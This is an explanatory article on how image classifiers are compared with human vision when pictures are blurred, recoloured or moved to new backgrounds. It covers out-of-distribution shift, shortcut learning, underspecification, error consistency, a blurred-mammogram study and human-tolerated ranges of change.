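# Comparing Image Classifiers with Human Vision When the Picture Changes but the Object Does Not

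## What is compared when an image classifier is tested against people?

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "zebra", "truck" or "teapot". Researchers test classifiers against people by showing both the same pictures and comparing the categories they name. On ordinary photographs, modern programs can be right as often as people are. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that equal accuracy does not guarantee that people and programs reach their answers in similar ways. Experimenters therefore alter the picture but not the object in it. They blur the picture, remove its colour or put the object somewhere unusual, and compare which pictures people and programs name correctly, name incorrectly or cannot name at all.

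In this research, a clean image is an ordinary photograph before anyone has altered it. A perturbation is any controlled change to an image, such as added noise, a new background or a new viewpoint. Its severity is the strength of the change, which the experimenter sets with a parameter such as the width of a blur.

### From picture to category

To a classifier a picture is a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, comes to about 150,000 of them. The program, a neural network, transforms these numbers in a series of layers and ends with one score for each category on its list. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

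p(zebra) = exp(score for zebra) ÷ the sum of exp(score) over all categories

Suppose the list holds only zebra, giraffe and tiger, and the classifier gives a photograph scores of 4, 2 and 1. The probabilities are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and "zebra" counts as its answer.

This classifier's probabilities add up to one whatever the picture shows, so it still gives a photograph of a truck an animal's name. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), who introduced *VisAlign*, a dataset for comparing models with people, observe that a person who finds none of the listed objects in an image typically declines to choose, while a model may answer anyway unless it has been trained to abstain. Abstaining here means declining to name a category because the object is absent, not on the list or unrecognisable.

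Most comparisons include three families of model. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) slide small filters across the picture, so early layers respond to small neighbourhoods of pixels and later layers combine those responses over wider areas. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) lists the assumptions about pictures built into this design: neighbouring pixels are more closely related than distant ones, a pattern that moves across the picture produces the same response in its new place, and small parts combine into larger ones.

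Vision transformers (ViTs), the subject of *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), lack much of the structure built into CNNs. They cut the picture into square patches and process the patches as a sequence, much as a language model processes words, and can compare any patch with any other. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a picture of 50,176 pixels becomes a sequence of 196 patches. A ViT has to learn much of what is built into a CNN from examples, which takes data. According to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), ViTs trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, scored a few percentage points lower than CNNs of the same size. ViTs first trained on much larger collections matched or beat the best models.

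Vision-language models (VLMs) learn from pictures together with text. The best-known early example, CLIP, learned to represent pictures and captions as lists of numbers, with a picture and its caption getting similar lists. To classify a photograph, an experimenter writes out the category names and picks the one whose list is closest to the photograph's. Newer systems such as GPT-4o accept a picture and a written question and reply in words.

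These family names overlap. "CNN" and "ViT" describe how a network is built, while "VLM" describes what it learned from, and the half of a VLM such as CLIP that processes pictures can be a ViT. A difference in how human "ViTs" and "VLMs" seem may therefore come entirely from the training data rather than the architecture.

### Training data and unfamiliar pictures

During training, a program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels on a large set of examples. The training distribution is the range of pictures from which those examples came, including how common each kind is. Most models are built on the assumption that the pictures a model is given in use will come from the same distribution. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-world assumption. A picture that does not come from the training distribution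 is called out-of-distribution, or OOD.

Whether a picture is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on a particular model's training data, so the same blurred photograph can be OOD for one model but not for another. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that noise and blur were new to networks trained on clean ImageNet photographs but are not new to networks trained on LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images that includes many noisy and blurred pictures. Li and colleagues measured the difference using the Fréchet inception distance, a statistical distance between sets of images. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C, an older test set with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, and about 70 for their own deliberately bizarre distortions. The calculation uses features extracted by a CLIP-trained network, so the distances depend on how that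 network encodes images, and the two figures are better read as a ranking than as amounts.

The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) has no obvious meaning for people, because nobody can look up all the pictures a person has seen. Xu and colleagues therefore redefine OOD for people as difficulty. The further human accuracy in a condition falls below its level on clean images, the further out of distribution they consider that condition. Readers of this literature have to check which definition is in use, since a picture can be new to a model but easy for a person.

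A picture can also be unfamiliar in two quite different ways. Write X for the picture and Y for its correct label. P(X) is then the frequency with which different pictures occur, and P(Y | X) is the probability of each label given the picture. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift ("covariate" being a statistician's word for an input) by two conditions:

P(X) in training ≠ P(X) at test

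P(Y | X) in training = P(Y | X) at test

In a covariate shift, the pictures change but the rule that links a picture to its label stays the same. A classifier trained on zebras in daylight faces a covariate shift when it is shown zebras at dusk, and it should still label them as zebras. If it is shown an animal that was not among its training categories, it faces a change of category, usually called a semantic shift, and it should decline to label the animal. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes, so a test can vary either or both.

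The second condition, that the two P(Y | X) terms are equal, is harder to satisfy than it looks. An experimenter who blurs a photograph of a zebra and keeps the label "zebra" assumes the terms are equal without measuring them. If the blur is so heavy that people would no longer call the animal a zebra, the assumption is false, and the model's apparent error may not be an error.

### One zebra, four changes

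In this research, object identity means the category of an image's main object, such as "zebra", not which individual zebra it is. A perturbation preserves identity if people still assign the object to the same category afterwards. We can illustrate this with a photograph of a zebra standing on grass, in full colour and good focus, changed in four ways.

Converting a colour photograph of a zebra on grass to greyscale removes the green of the grass but keeps the differences in brightness, so the stripes and outline remain. People still call the animal a zebra. For a classifier trained almost entirely on colour photographs, this is a covariate shift, meaning that the input differs from the training data while the correct answer stays the same.

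Blur is less simple because its effect depends on how far it mixes each pixel with its neighbours. A narrow blur softens the edges. A blur wider than a zebra's stripes averages black and white to grey, leaving a horse-shaped figure, and an even wider blur leaves a smudge. Blur therefore preserves identity up to some severity, which can only be determined by asking people what they see. For this reason, Lee and colleagues put their blurred and cropped animals in a group they call "Uncertain".

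When a zebra is moved from grass to a city street, most of the picture changes but the object's identity does not. Lee and colleagues include a zebra crossing a road among their test images because classifiers have sometimes based their answers on backgrounds. A network that relied on the grass will fail on this image, while people have no trouble with it. The researchers made these scenes with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text, so the zebra in the street is not the same individual as the one on the grass. Its identity still counts as unchanged under the definition above, because the category is the same.

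The last change replaces the zebra with a donkey and keeps the grass, the light and the pose, so the object's identity changes. The right answer is now "donkey" if the list of possible answers includes it. The list of ten mammals that Lee and colleagues use has zebras but no donkeys, so the right response there is to abstain. Measured pixel by pixel, this swap may well alter the photograph less than the move to the street did. The amount of change in a picture therefore doesn't show whether the object's identity has changed. Researchers also disagree about borderline cases, such as a drawing of a zebra or a creature that is half zebra and half elephant.

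### The origin in vision neuroscience

The idea of a change that preserves an object's identity came to this field from neuroscience. *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) defined object recognition as the ability to tell a named object, or a set of objects, from everything else over a range of "identity-preserving transformations" of its image on the retina, such as changes in position, distance and pose. The definition covered recognising a particular face as well as recognising a car as a car, but classifier tests have mostly kept only the task of recognising the category.

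DiCarlo and Cox used geometry to explain why recognition is difficult. The eye sends each glimpse to the brain through about a million nerve cells, the retinal ganglion cells, so a glimpse can be described as a list of a million numbers, or a point in a space of a million dimensions. When the face in view turns a little, the point moves a little. All the images that one face could produce form a continuous curved surface, called the object's manifold, and a second face has its own. In the retina's signals, the two surfaces are crumpled together like two sheets of paper. They do not cross, so the information needed to tell the faces apart is present, but no flat boundary can divide the two surfaces. On this account, recognition means re-describing the image in stages until the surfaces are flat enough for a simple boundary to separate them.

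Some of the evidence came from recordings of about 200 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the monkey's visual pathway. A linear classifier, which can draw only flat boundaries between categories, identified an object's category from the firing of these neurons despite changes in the object's position and size. The same method failed on an equally large population of simulated neurons from V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

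DiCarlo and Cox suggested that the brain might use the timing of images to learn which changes preserve an object's identity. Images that reach the eye in quick succession usually come from the same objects, so the differences between them are probably in pose, position or light. Most classifiers train on unrelated still photographs, which lack this timing information.

*How Does the Brain Solve Visual Object Recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) later added background context to the list of identity-preserving transformations, so the list covers the zebra in the street. *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing* uses the weaker word "tolerant" instead of "invariant" because a visual system can cope with a change to a greater or lesser degree. *Feedforward object-vision models only tolerate small image variations compared to human*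 applied this idea in comparing computer models with people.

When an animal turns its head, the information needed to recognise it is usually still in the image, but in a form that is hard to use. DiCarlo and Cox thought this was the typical problem in everyday vision. Heavy blur and noise, however, destroy information, and no re-description of the image can recover it. A model that fails to recognise a zebra seen from behind and one that fails to recognise a zebra obscured by heavy noise may therefore be failing for unrelated reasons.

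### Three things called alignment

Researchers often use "alignment" to mean how closely a model matches people, but the word has at least three uses. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes behavioural alignment (two systems give matching outputs), representational alignment (their internal representations agree) and value alignment (a system is consistent with human values).

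The simplest thing to compare is the answers. A person and a model match when both call a zebra in the street a "zebra", and also when both call it a "horse" because blur has erased its stripes. A common score called error consistency measures how much two observers get the same images right and wrong beyond what chance would produce. Two observers can give the same answers even if they process the images differently. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues compare this to two sorting algorithms that work quite differently but return the same sorted list. A mismatch is firmer evidence, because the observers must then differ either in how they represent the image or in how they turn that representation into an answer.

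*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used an odd-one-out task to compare which objects networks and people represent as similar. People had given 1.46 million responses, each time picking the image least like the other two in a set of three. For each network, the researchers compared its internal lists of numbers for the three images, found the most similar pair and counted the remaining image as the network's choice. Guessing would agree with people a third of the time, and the highest attainable agreement was about 67% because people disagree among themselves. Across the networks, agreement with people had almost no correlation with accuracy at naming the objects in ImageNet images (r = 0.099).

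Value alignment concerns goals, preferences and ethical principles. Lee and colleagues class visual alignment as a branch of it and treat similarity to human perception as a possible proxy for safe behaviour. A recognition test may not support that use, because a classifier could agree with people about what every image shows and still serve a purpose they would reject. Here, alignment means how closely a classifier's answers to images match people's, including their errors and uncertainty.

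## What does a test on ordinary photographs fail to show?

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 ordinary photographs, half of zebras and half of camels. In 950 of them, the zebras stand on grass and the camels on sand. In the other 50, the backgrounds are swapped. Classifier A bases its answer on the animal and is right on 95% of the photographs, missing only ones in which the animal is tiny or half hidden. Classifier B ignores the animal and answers "zebra" for grass and "camel" for sand, so it is also right on 95%.

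Now an experimenter puts every zebra on sand and every camel on grass. People can still name the animals, so the change preserves identity. A stays at 95%, provided the new backgrounds don't make any animal harder to see. B falls to 0% because every background now indicates the wrong animal. If the experimenter had assigned the two backgrounds at random, B would have scored about 50%.

The difference is visible in the clean photographs, where B misclassifies all 50 with the odd background and A probably misclassifies two or three of them. But both classifiers score 95% overall, so the experimenter would have no reason to check those 50 separately without already knowing that backgrounds matter.

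### Shortcuts

B's rule is a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned these positions, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

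At least three rules fit those training pictures: sorting by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three give the same answers on new pictures from the same source, so a test on those pictures cannot show which rule the network learned. Such a test catches overfitting, where a rule works on the training pictures but fails on new ones of the same kind, but it misses a shortcut, which works on both. Position really did predict the label in the training data, so the network's rule is wrong only because people wanted it to sort by shape.

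Geirhos and colleagues collected cases from real photographs too. Networks failed to recognise cows on a beach, and one labelled an empty green hillside "a herd of grazing sheep". A network that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scans, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. It did much worse on scans from new hospitals. People also use context and respond faster to an object in its usual surroundings, but removing the context harms their answers far less than it harms a network's.

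Those cases date from 2020 or earlier, and newer models are trained on much larger and more varied collections. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 vision-language models, including GPT-4o and o3, for shortcuts. The researchers started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures, and GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out errors that a misleading cue could explain, such as answering that the weather is rainy because someone is holding an umbrella in sunshine. The reviewers accepted 194. For each one, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

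On the generated images with the cue, o3 answered 50% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 47%. On questions drawn at random from the same sources they scored 85% and 83%, and guessing would have scored about 41%. Part of that gap comes from selection, since the researchers chose questions on which a model had already failed. Answering questions about a scene is also a broader task than naming its main object. The 194 accepted errors may be the more useful figure for anyone who relies on benchmark totals. They are about 0.35% of all the questions, so a model that corrected every one would gain about a third of a percentage point. GPT-4o screened its own errors first and may have missed some. A year later, *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still describes models of this kind as liable to rely on the background when the object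 is absent or contradicts it.

### Equal scores from unequal models

Classifiers A and B were made to differ for the example, but similar differences arise by accident when engineers train the same network several times. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally on held-out data from the training distribution. Which model it returns may depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets things like the network's starting values.

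Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. This rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days, and when β = 0.7 per day and D = 2 days, so the two epidemics look the same in early case counts. In the standard model, though, the first peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with less than 5%. Similarly, many different networks can do equally well on clean images.

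D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data favor the wrong rule. For example, doctors sometimes draw in ink around a skin lesion they suspect is cancerous. A network that uses the ink will score higher on ordinary test images, so every retrained copy should pick up the same fault. If the training procedure is underspecified, the copies should have different faults.

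To find out, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard CNN, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger CNN first trained on a much bigger collection of images. The BiT copies shared this earlier training and differed only in how their final training on ImageNet began. The researchers tested all the copies on the strongest corruptions in ImageNet-C and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

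| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies had almost the same scores on clean images, but the ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as widely on pixelated images. A copy's clean score did not reliably predict its score on any of the corruptions. The copies also disagreed with one another more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs from the categories the two datasets share. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers about 25% of the time on those ImageNet photographs and 51% of the time on ObjectNet. For BiT, the figures were 9% and 25%.

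The spread between seeds is still small compared with the average drop in accuracy. Pixelation cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.9% to 19.7%, and changing the seed typically moved the lower figure by two or three points. Underspecification explains why near-identical networks differ in accuracy under pixelation, but not why they all do badly. The experiment also had no human participants and used only the highest severity, although rankings of models can change with severity.

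The same team repeated the exercise with medical images. Ten copies of a network for diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test images (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had similar levels of confidence in their answers for the four familiar cameras but clearly different levels for the new one. The evidence from ten copies of a skin-condition network is weaker. Their accuracy seemed to vary more within particular skin types than overall, but only one of the four types the researchers checked showed more variation than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03).

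### Few errors, and what a tie suggests

Clean images make it hard to tell whether a person and a network fail on the same pictures, because both make so few errors. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, report that people and CNNs both named about 96% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly when choosing among 16 broad categories. At that accuracy, an observer makes about six errors in a test of 160 pictures. If a person's errors and a network's were unrelated, the number of pictures that both got wrong would average 0.04 × 0.04 × 160, or about 0.26. Three such tests in four would probably contain no shared error.

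That leaves almost no images for measuring misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers give the same wrong label, because Xu and colleagues compute it only on images that both get wrong. Error consistency also has an arithmetical problem when accuracy is nearly perfect. Harder pictures produce more errors. When the experiment used 160 black silhouettes of objects, people averaged 75% and the CNNs 54%, so a person and a CNN would both be wrong on about 18 pictures even if their errors were unrelated. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann therefore require accuracy to be below perfect but above chance, since the errors of an observer who is only guessing are also uninformative. Experimenters can perturb pictures to bring accuracy into this range, and LAION-C's distortions likewise push models well below their accuracy on clean images.

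A tie at 96% also does not show that people and networks recognise objects in the same way. The researchers tested whether they do with 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Error consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.33 between two people but was only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual pathway.

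Higher accuracy had not brought the networks closer to people on these pictures. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, reached 0.08. But on silhouettes, the networks that were more accurate on ImageNet made errors somewhat more like people's, so the finding depends on the type of picture. It also covers only networks from 2020 and earlier.

### Blurred mammograms

In medicine, agreement between people and networks that holds only on ordinary images can hide a risk to patients. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) blurred mammograms to find out whether radiologists and networks rely on the same details to detect breast cancer. They used a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps broad patches of light and dark.

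Ten radiologists read the same 720 screening exams and judged whether each breast contained a malignant lesion. The exams were shown at nine severities of blur, from none to a filter at a scale of 4 millimetres on the breast. Each radiologist saw each exam only once, at a randomly chosen severity, so that memory of an earlier reading could not help. Five networks, trained on unblurred images from different random starting points, judged every exam at every severity.

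Because each radiologist had read each exam at only one severity, the researchers used a statistical model to fill in the rest:

P(reader calls the breast malignant) = σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

The function σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The term b varies with the type of lesion, μ with the case and ν with the reader's habits. The effect of the blur is γ, which the researchers estimated separately for each severity and type of lesion. They also measured how far apart a reader's answers were for malignant and non-malignant cases.

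For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blur made the networks less confident and less able to separate malignant from non-malignant cases, but it had almost no effect on the radiologists. The networks must have been using fine detail that the radiologists did not need. Seven radiologists also marked the regions they found most suspicious in 120 of the exams. Blurring only the area outside those regions hurt the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. Much of the detail the networks relied on was therefore in areas the radiologists found less suspicious.

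The result was different for microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that show up as white specks. Blur hurt both radiologists and networks, as one would expect when it wipes out the specks, so the same blur that preserved the identity of soft-tissue lesions damaged the identity of microcalcifications. Makino and colleagues concluded in a 2020 preprint that radiologists and networks also used different fine detail for microcalcifications, but in the published paper they call the comparison inconclusive. When they pooled both types of lesion, radiologists and networks appeared to respond to blur in much the same way, and the difference found for soft tissue no longer showed.

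One objection is that the networks had not been trained on blurred images. The researchers trained new networks on blurred mammograms, and for soft tissue lesions these separated the cases about as well as the original networks did on sharp images. The original networks had therefore relied on fine detail they did not need for these lesions. The study also had only about 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, which gave roughly 33 readings by radiologists at each blur severity, so it could have missed a modest effect of blur on the radiologists. The difference between the networks and the radiologists is better supported than the claim that blur had no effect on the radiologists.

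### Comparing errors without altering the picture

People and networks also make errors on unaltered images. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as "cat" and "truck". The human answers were three sets of labels from an existing crowdsourced dataset, and they were 81.9% to 82.8% correct. The networks were trained on the same crowd's answers to 40,000 other images, using 13 methods designed to cope with unreliable labels, and were 84.5% to 90.0% correct. Each network and each set of human labels had at least 1,000 errors on the 10,000 test images.

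Liu and colleagues scored how well one observer's successes and failures matched another's, on a scale where unrelated errors give about 0.5. Networks scored 0.46 to 0.49 when compared with people and 0.59 or higher when compared with one another, even if they had been trained on different people's labels. People were also more accurate than the networks on the images the networks were least confident about.

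The researchers then paired observers and counted an ideal pair as right whenever either member was right. One network (85.0% alone) reached 95.8% with a person who scored 81.9%, but only 92.3% with a second network that scored 90.0%. We can use these figures to check the matching scores. The network and the person must both have been wrong on about 418 of the 10,000 images, compared with about 273 if their errors were unrelated. The two networks were both wrong on about 766, compared with an expected 151. By this count, the network shared more errors with the person than chance would predict, but it shared far more with the other network.

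So errors on clean images can be compared when there are enough of them, but the quality of the human answers is a harder problem. Some of the crowd's errors may be slips of attention, which would match nobody else's errors. Liu and colleagues found that people often failed to repeat one another's mistakes too. Careless labelling could therefore account for part of the apparent gap between people and networks. Liu and colleagues also caution that results from CIFAR-10 may not carry over to other image collections.

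Difficult natural images are another option. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) compares errors on one synthetic dataset and three challenging naturalistic ones, including videos of human activities. An object in such images may be small, badly lit and in an odd place all at once. If a person and a network fail on different images, the experimenter learns that they differ but not which of these conditions caused the difference. Makino and colleagues chose blur over the more realistic test of moving a network to a new hospital because nobody can say exactly what changes in the images after such a move.

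## When does a changed picture still show the same object?

Researchers use three criteria to decide whether an altered picture still shows the same object, often without saying which one they are using. The inherited label is the source photograph's label, carried over without anyone looking at the altered picture. Recoverability means the altered picture still holds enough information for some system to work out that label. Human naming means people who see the altered picture still give the object that name. "Identity-preserving" has so far referred to this third criterion.

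The three criteria agree on a sharp photograph of a zebra, but heavy blur separates them. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, weighted by a bell curve of width σ. For smooth, evenly spaced stripes that repeat every λ pixels, the fraction of contrast left after the blur is

exp(−2π²σ² ÷ λ²)

Suppose the zebra's stripes repeat every 8 pixels and run from black to white, a span of 255 grey levels. A Gaussian blur with σ = 4 pixels leaves about 0.7% of the contrast, so light and dark stripes differ by about two grey levels. In a brief glimpse, most people would probably see a plain grey horse, but a program could find the stripes by amplifying the difference a hundredfold. With σ = 8 pixels, the difference is less than a millionth of a grey level and is lost when the picture is stored in whole numbers. Both blurred pictures inherit the label "zebra" from the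 original.

Another weakness of recoverability is that a network may recover the label from the background instead of the object. For example, a network whose training pictures showed zebras only on green grass might still label a picture "zebra" when the animal is too blurred to recognize, because the green survives almost any blur. Training a network further on the altered pictures, as Li and colleagues did for LAION-C, can show that information about the label remains, but not that it comes from the object.

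These criteria are easy to confuse. *MoireDB* (2025), which introduces a set of computer-generated interference patterns for training networks, states in general terms that noise and compression do not stop people from identifying images accurately. That is true of mild noise, but benchmarks such as ImageNet-C also contain strong noise, and they keep the original image's label at every severity.

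### P(Y | X) as severity rises

A covariate shift leaves P(Y | X) unchanged. A training set of sharp photographs cannot show whether this holds for heavily blurred pictures, because it contains none, so someone has to supply a labelling rule that covers them. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this rule an oracle. It assigns every image either to a category or to a "garbage class" of images that cannot be labelled. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the oracle is a group of people.

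If people's answers decide what a picture shows, a changed picture of a zebra no longer counts as a zebra once people stop answering "zebra". Labels copied from the original pictures don't show where that happens. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of zebras and horses, blurred until nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. P(zebra | picture) was 1 for the sharp zebras and is now 0.5 for every picture. No observer can expect to score above 50%, so a model that drops from 100% to 50% seems to have become much worse, although it is doing as well as anyone could.

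Some researchers have adjusted their tests or training to account for changes that hide the object. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a network's internal representation of an image, uses ImageNet-C but leaves out the highest of its five severity levels because the object is often obscured. It supports this choice with example pictures and the drop in CLIP's accuracy, but a drop in a model's accuracy cannot establish what people see.

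Another option is to lower the confidence attached to a label as the alteration gets stronger. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) describes training of this kind, in which a blurred zebra might count as 70% zebra. The researchers set the confidence using data on human vision and the accuracy of a stand-in network. They found the method valuable mainly when a single kind of alteration dominated the training. Asking many people to label each picture and recording how their answers divide would measure the drop in confidence directly.

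### Measuring the human-tolerated range

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) measured how far a picture can change before people's recognition suffers. They wanted requirements for vision software in systems such as self-driving cars, based on the principle that if a change does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the software's. They call the range of such changes the human-tolerated range.

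They first needed a scale of severity that did not depend on the settings of each alteration. Extra brightness can reveal an object in a dark photograph and wash it out in a bright one. Their scale, called visual change, compares the altered picture x′ with its original x:

Δv(x, x′) = 0, if the change is invisible or improves the picture

Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′), otherwise

VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing formula that uses the statistics of natural scenes to estimate how much visual information the altered picture retains. A value of 1 means the quality is as good as the original's.

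The researchers used a checklist of computer vision hazards to choose their alterations. Of 50 alterations in two existing collections, 45 could cause a hazard, and 31 of those could vary continuously. They tested eight. About 2,000 people recruited online judged whether pictures showed a "car" or "not car". Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to limit further visual processing. Each alteration had 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures, spread over the full range of visual change. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. People judged the originals under the same time limit, so the baseline includes the mistakes they make at a glance.

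Hu and colleagues grouped the pairs by visual change and worked out two figures for each group: how often people were right, and how often answers to the altered picture matched answers to the original. After smoothing the results, they used a one-sided binomial test to find where each figure dropped significantly below its baseline. The threshold for accuracy is t_c and the threshold for unchanged answers is t_p. These are the values for ImageNet photographs:

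| Alteration | t_c (accuracy) | t_p (unchanged answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift in colour channels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People could apparently tell cars from other things under almost any blur in the experiment, but a car's outline is enough for that. They might not manage the harder task of telling a zebra from a horse under the same blur. The thresholds also depend on the pictures. The JPEG threshold was 0.60 for the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10, instead of 0.94.

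This kind of threshold also depends on the amount of data. With more participants, the test would detect smaller drops and the tolerated range would shrink. Hu and colleagues checked that the range was stable by recomputing the curves from random subsets of 60% of the images, and the results agreed with the full set. But some agreement was expected because each subset was part of the full set.

### Two requirements and 13 models

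From these thresholds the researchers derived two requirements. Correctness-preservation means that a model's accuracy, m, is no lower on altered pictures within the human-tolerated range than on the originals:

m(altered, Δv ≤ t_c) ≥ m(original)

Prediction-preservation concerns s, the share of pictures for which the model gives the same answer before and after the alteration:

s(altered, Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ s(barely altered)

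The baseline is a barely altered picture because an unaltered one would always match itself. An engineer can check this requirement on unlabelled photographs because it doesn't depend on whether the predictions are correct. A model that calls a zebra a "horse" both before and after a blur has kept its prediction but was wrong both times. Conversely, a model can keep the same accuracy but make different errors after the change.

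None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues evaluated met the requirements at 95% confidence, but this is weaker evidence against them than it sounds. ResNet-50 was right on 99.53% of the original pictures and 99.08% of those with Gaussian noise, a shortfall of 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass, a model's shortfall plus 1.645 standard deviations had to be zero or less. With the same standard deviation, a model with no shortfall would also have failed. Several ImageNet models did slightly better than the prediction-preservation target on some alterations, but not by enough to pass.

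The larger shortfalls on CIFAR-10 are more convincing. A network trained with a method called RLAT fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. On frosted pictures it scored 98.8% on CIFAR-10-C, the standard benchmark, but only 94.1% across the human-tolerated range. Most of this weakness did not show up on the benchmark because its pictures are mostly only slightly changed. Both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C use five preset strengths for each alteration. ImageNet-C goes beyond the human-tolerated range for brightness but stops short of it for noise, blur and frost. That seems to conflict with the decision in *SwordBench* to drop the highest severity, but recognising one of many ImageNet categories is harder than spotting a car.

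Hu and colleagues also report models that rank high on accuracy but low on prediction-preservation. Their main example is a CIFAR-10 network that, under JPEG compression, ranked second of seven for accuracy and last for keeping its answers. In a two-choice task, an answer can change only from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so the network's error rates of 0.6% before compression and 3.4% after it allow at most about 4% of answers to change. That is hard to reconcile with the reported share of 6.4%, though the error rates and the share of changed answers may come from different counts. Accuracy can hide unstable answers, but this example is poor support for that idea.

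*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) extends the approach to the full, continuous range of visual change. The gap between people and networks was larger than earlier tests had detected, especially for blur. Some alterations affected people in similar ways, so human data on one might be reused for another without a new experiment.

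### When a model should change its answer

Tests with blur or frost look for a model that changes its answer when people do not. The reverse error is to keep the same answer after a change that alters the object. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call a change "nuisance" if the oracle's label stays the same and "semantic" if it does not. A good classifier is invariant, or insensitive, to nuisance changes. An excessively invariant one is insensitive to semantic changes too. An invariance-based adversarial example is a picture x* made from a picture x such that

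G(x*) = G(x), but o(x*) ≠ o(x)

Here o is the oracle's label and G is the network's answer, its category scores or the activity of one of its internal layers.

To find such pictures, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network in which every step can be reversed. It turns a picture into a list of as many numbers as the picture contains. The first 1,000 are its scores for ImageNet's categories, and the rest don't affect its answer. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but received exactly the first one's probabilities for all 1,000 categories. The network was a reasonable classifier, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet compared with 24.7% for ResNet-50. A similar attack worked on ResNet-152, an ordinary CNN, although the scores matched only approximately.

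Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the usual training objective, which favors scores that predict the label. Once a few features do that well, the objective does little to make the network use everything else in the picture that bears on the category.

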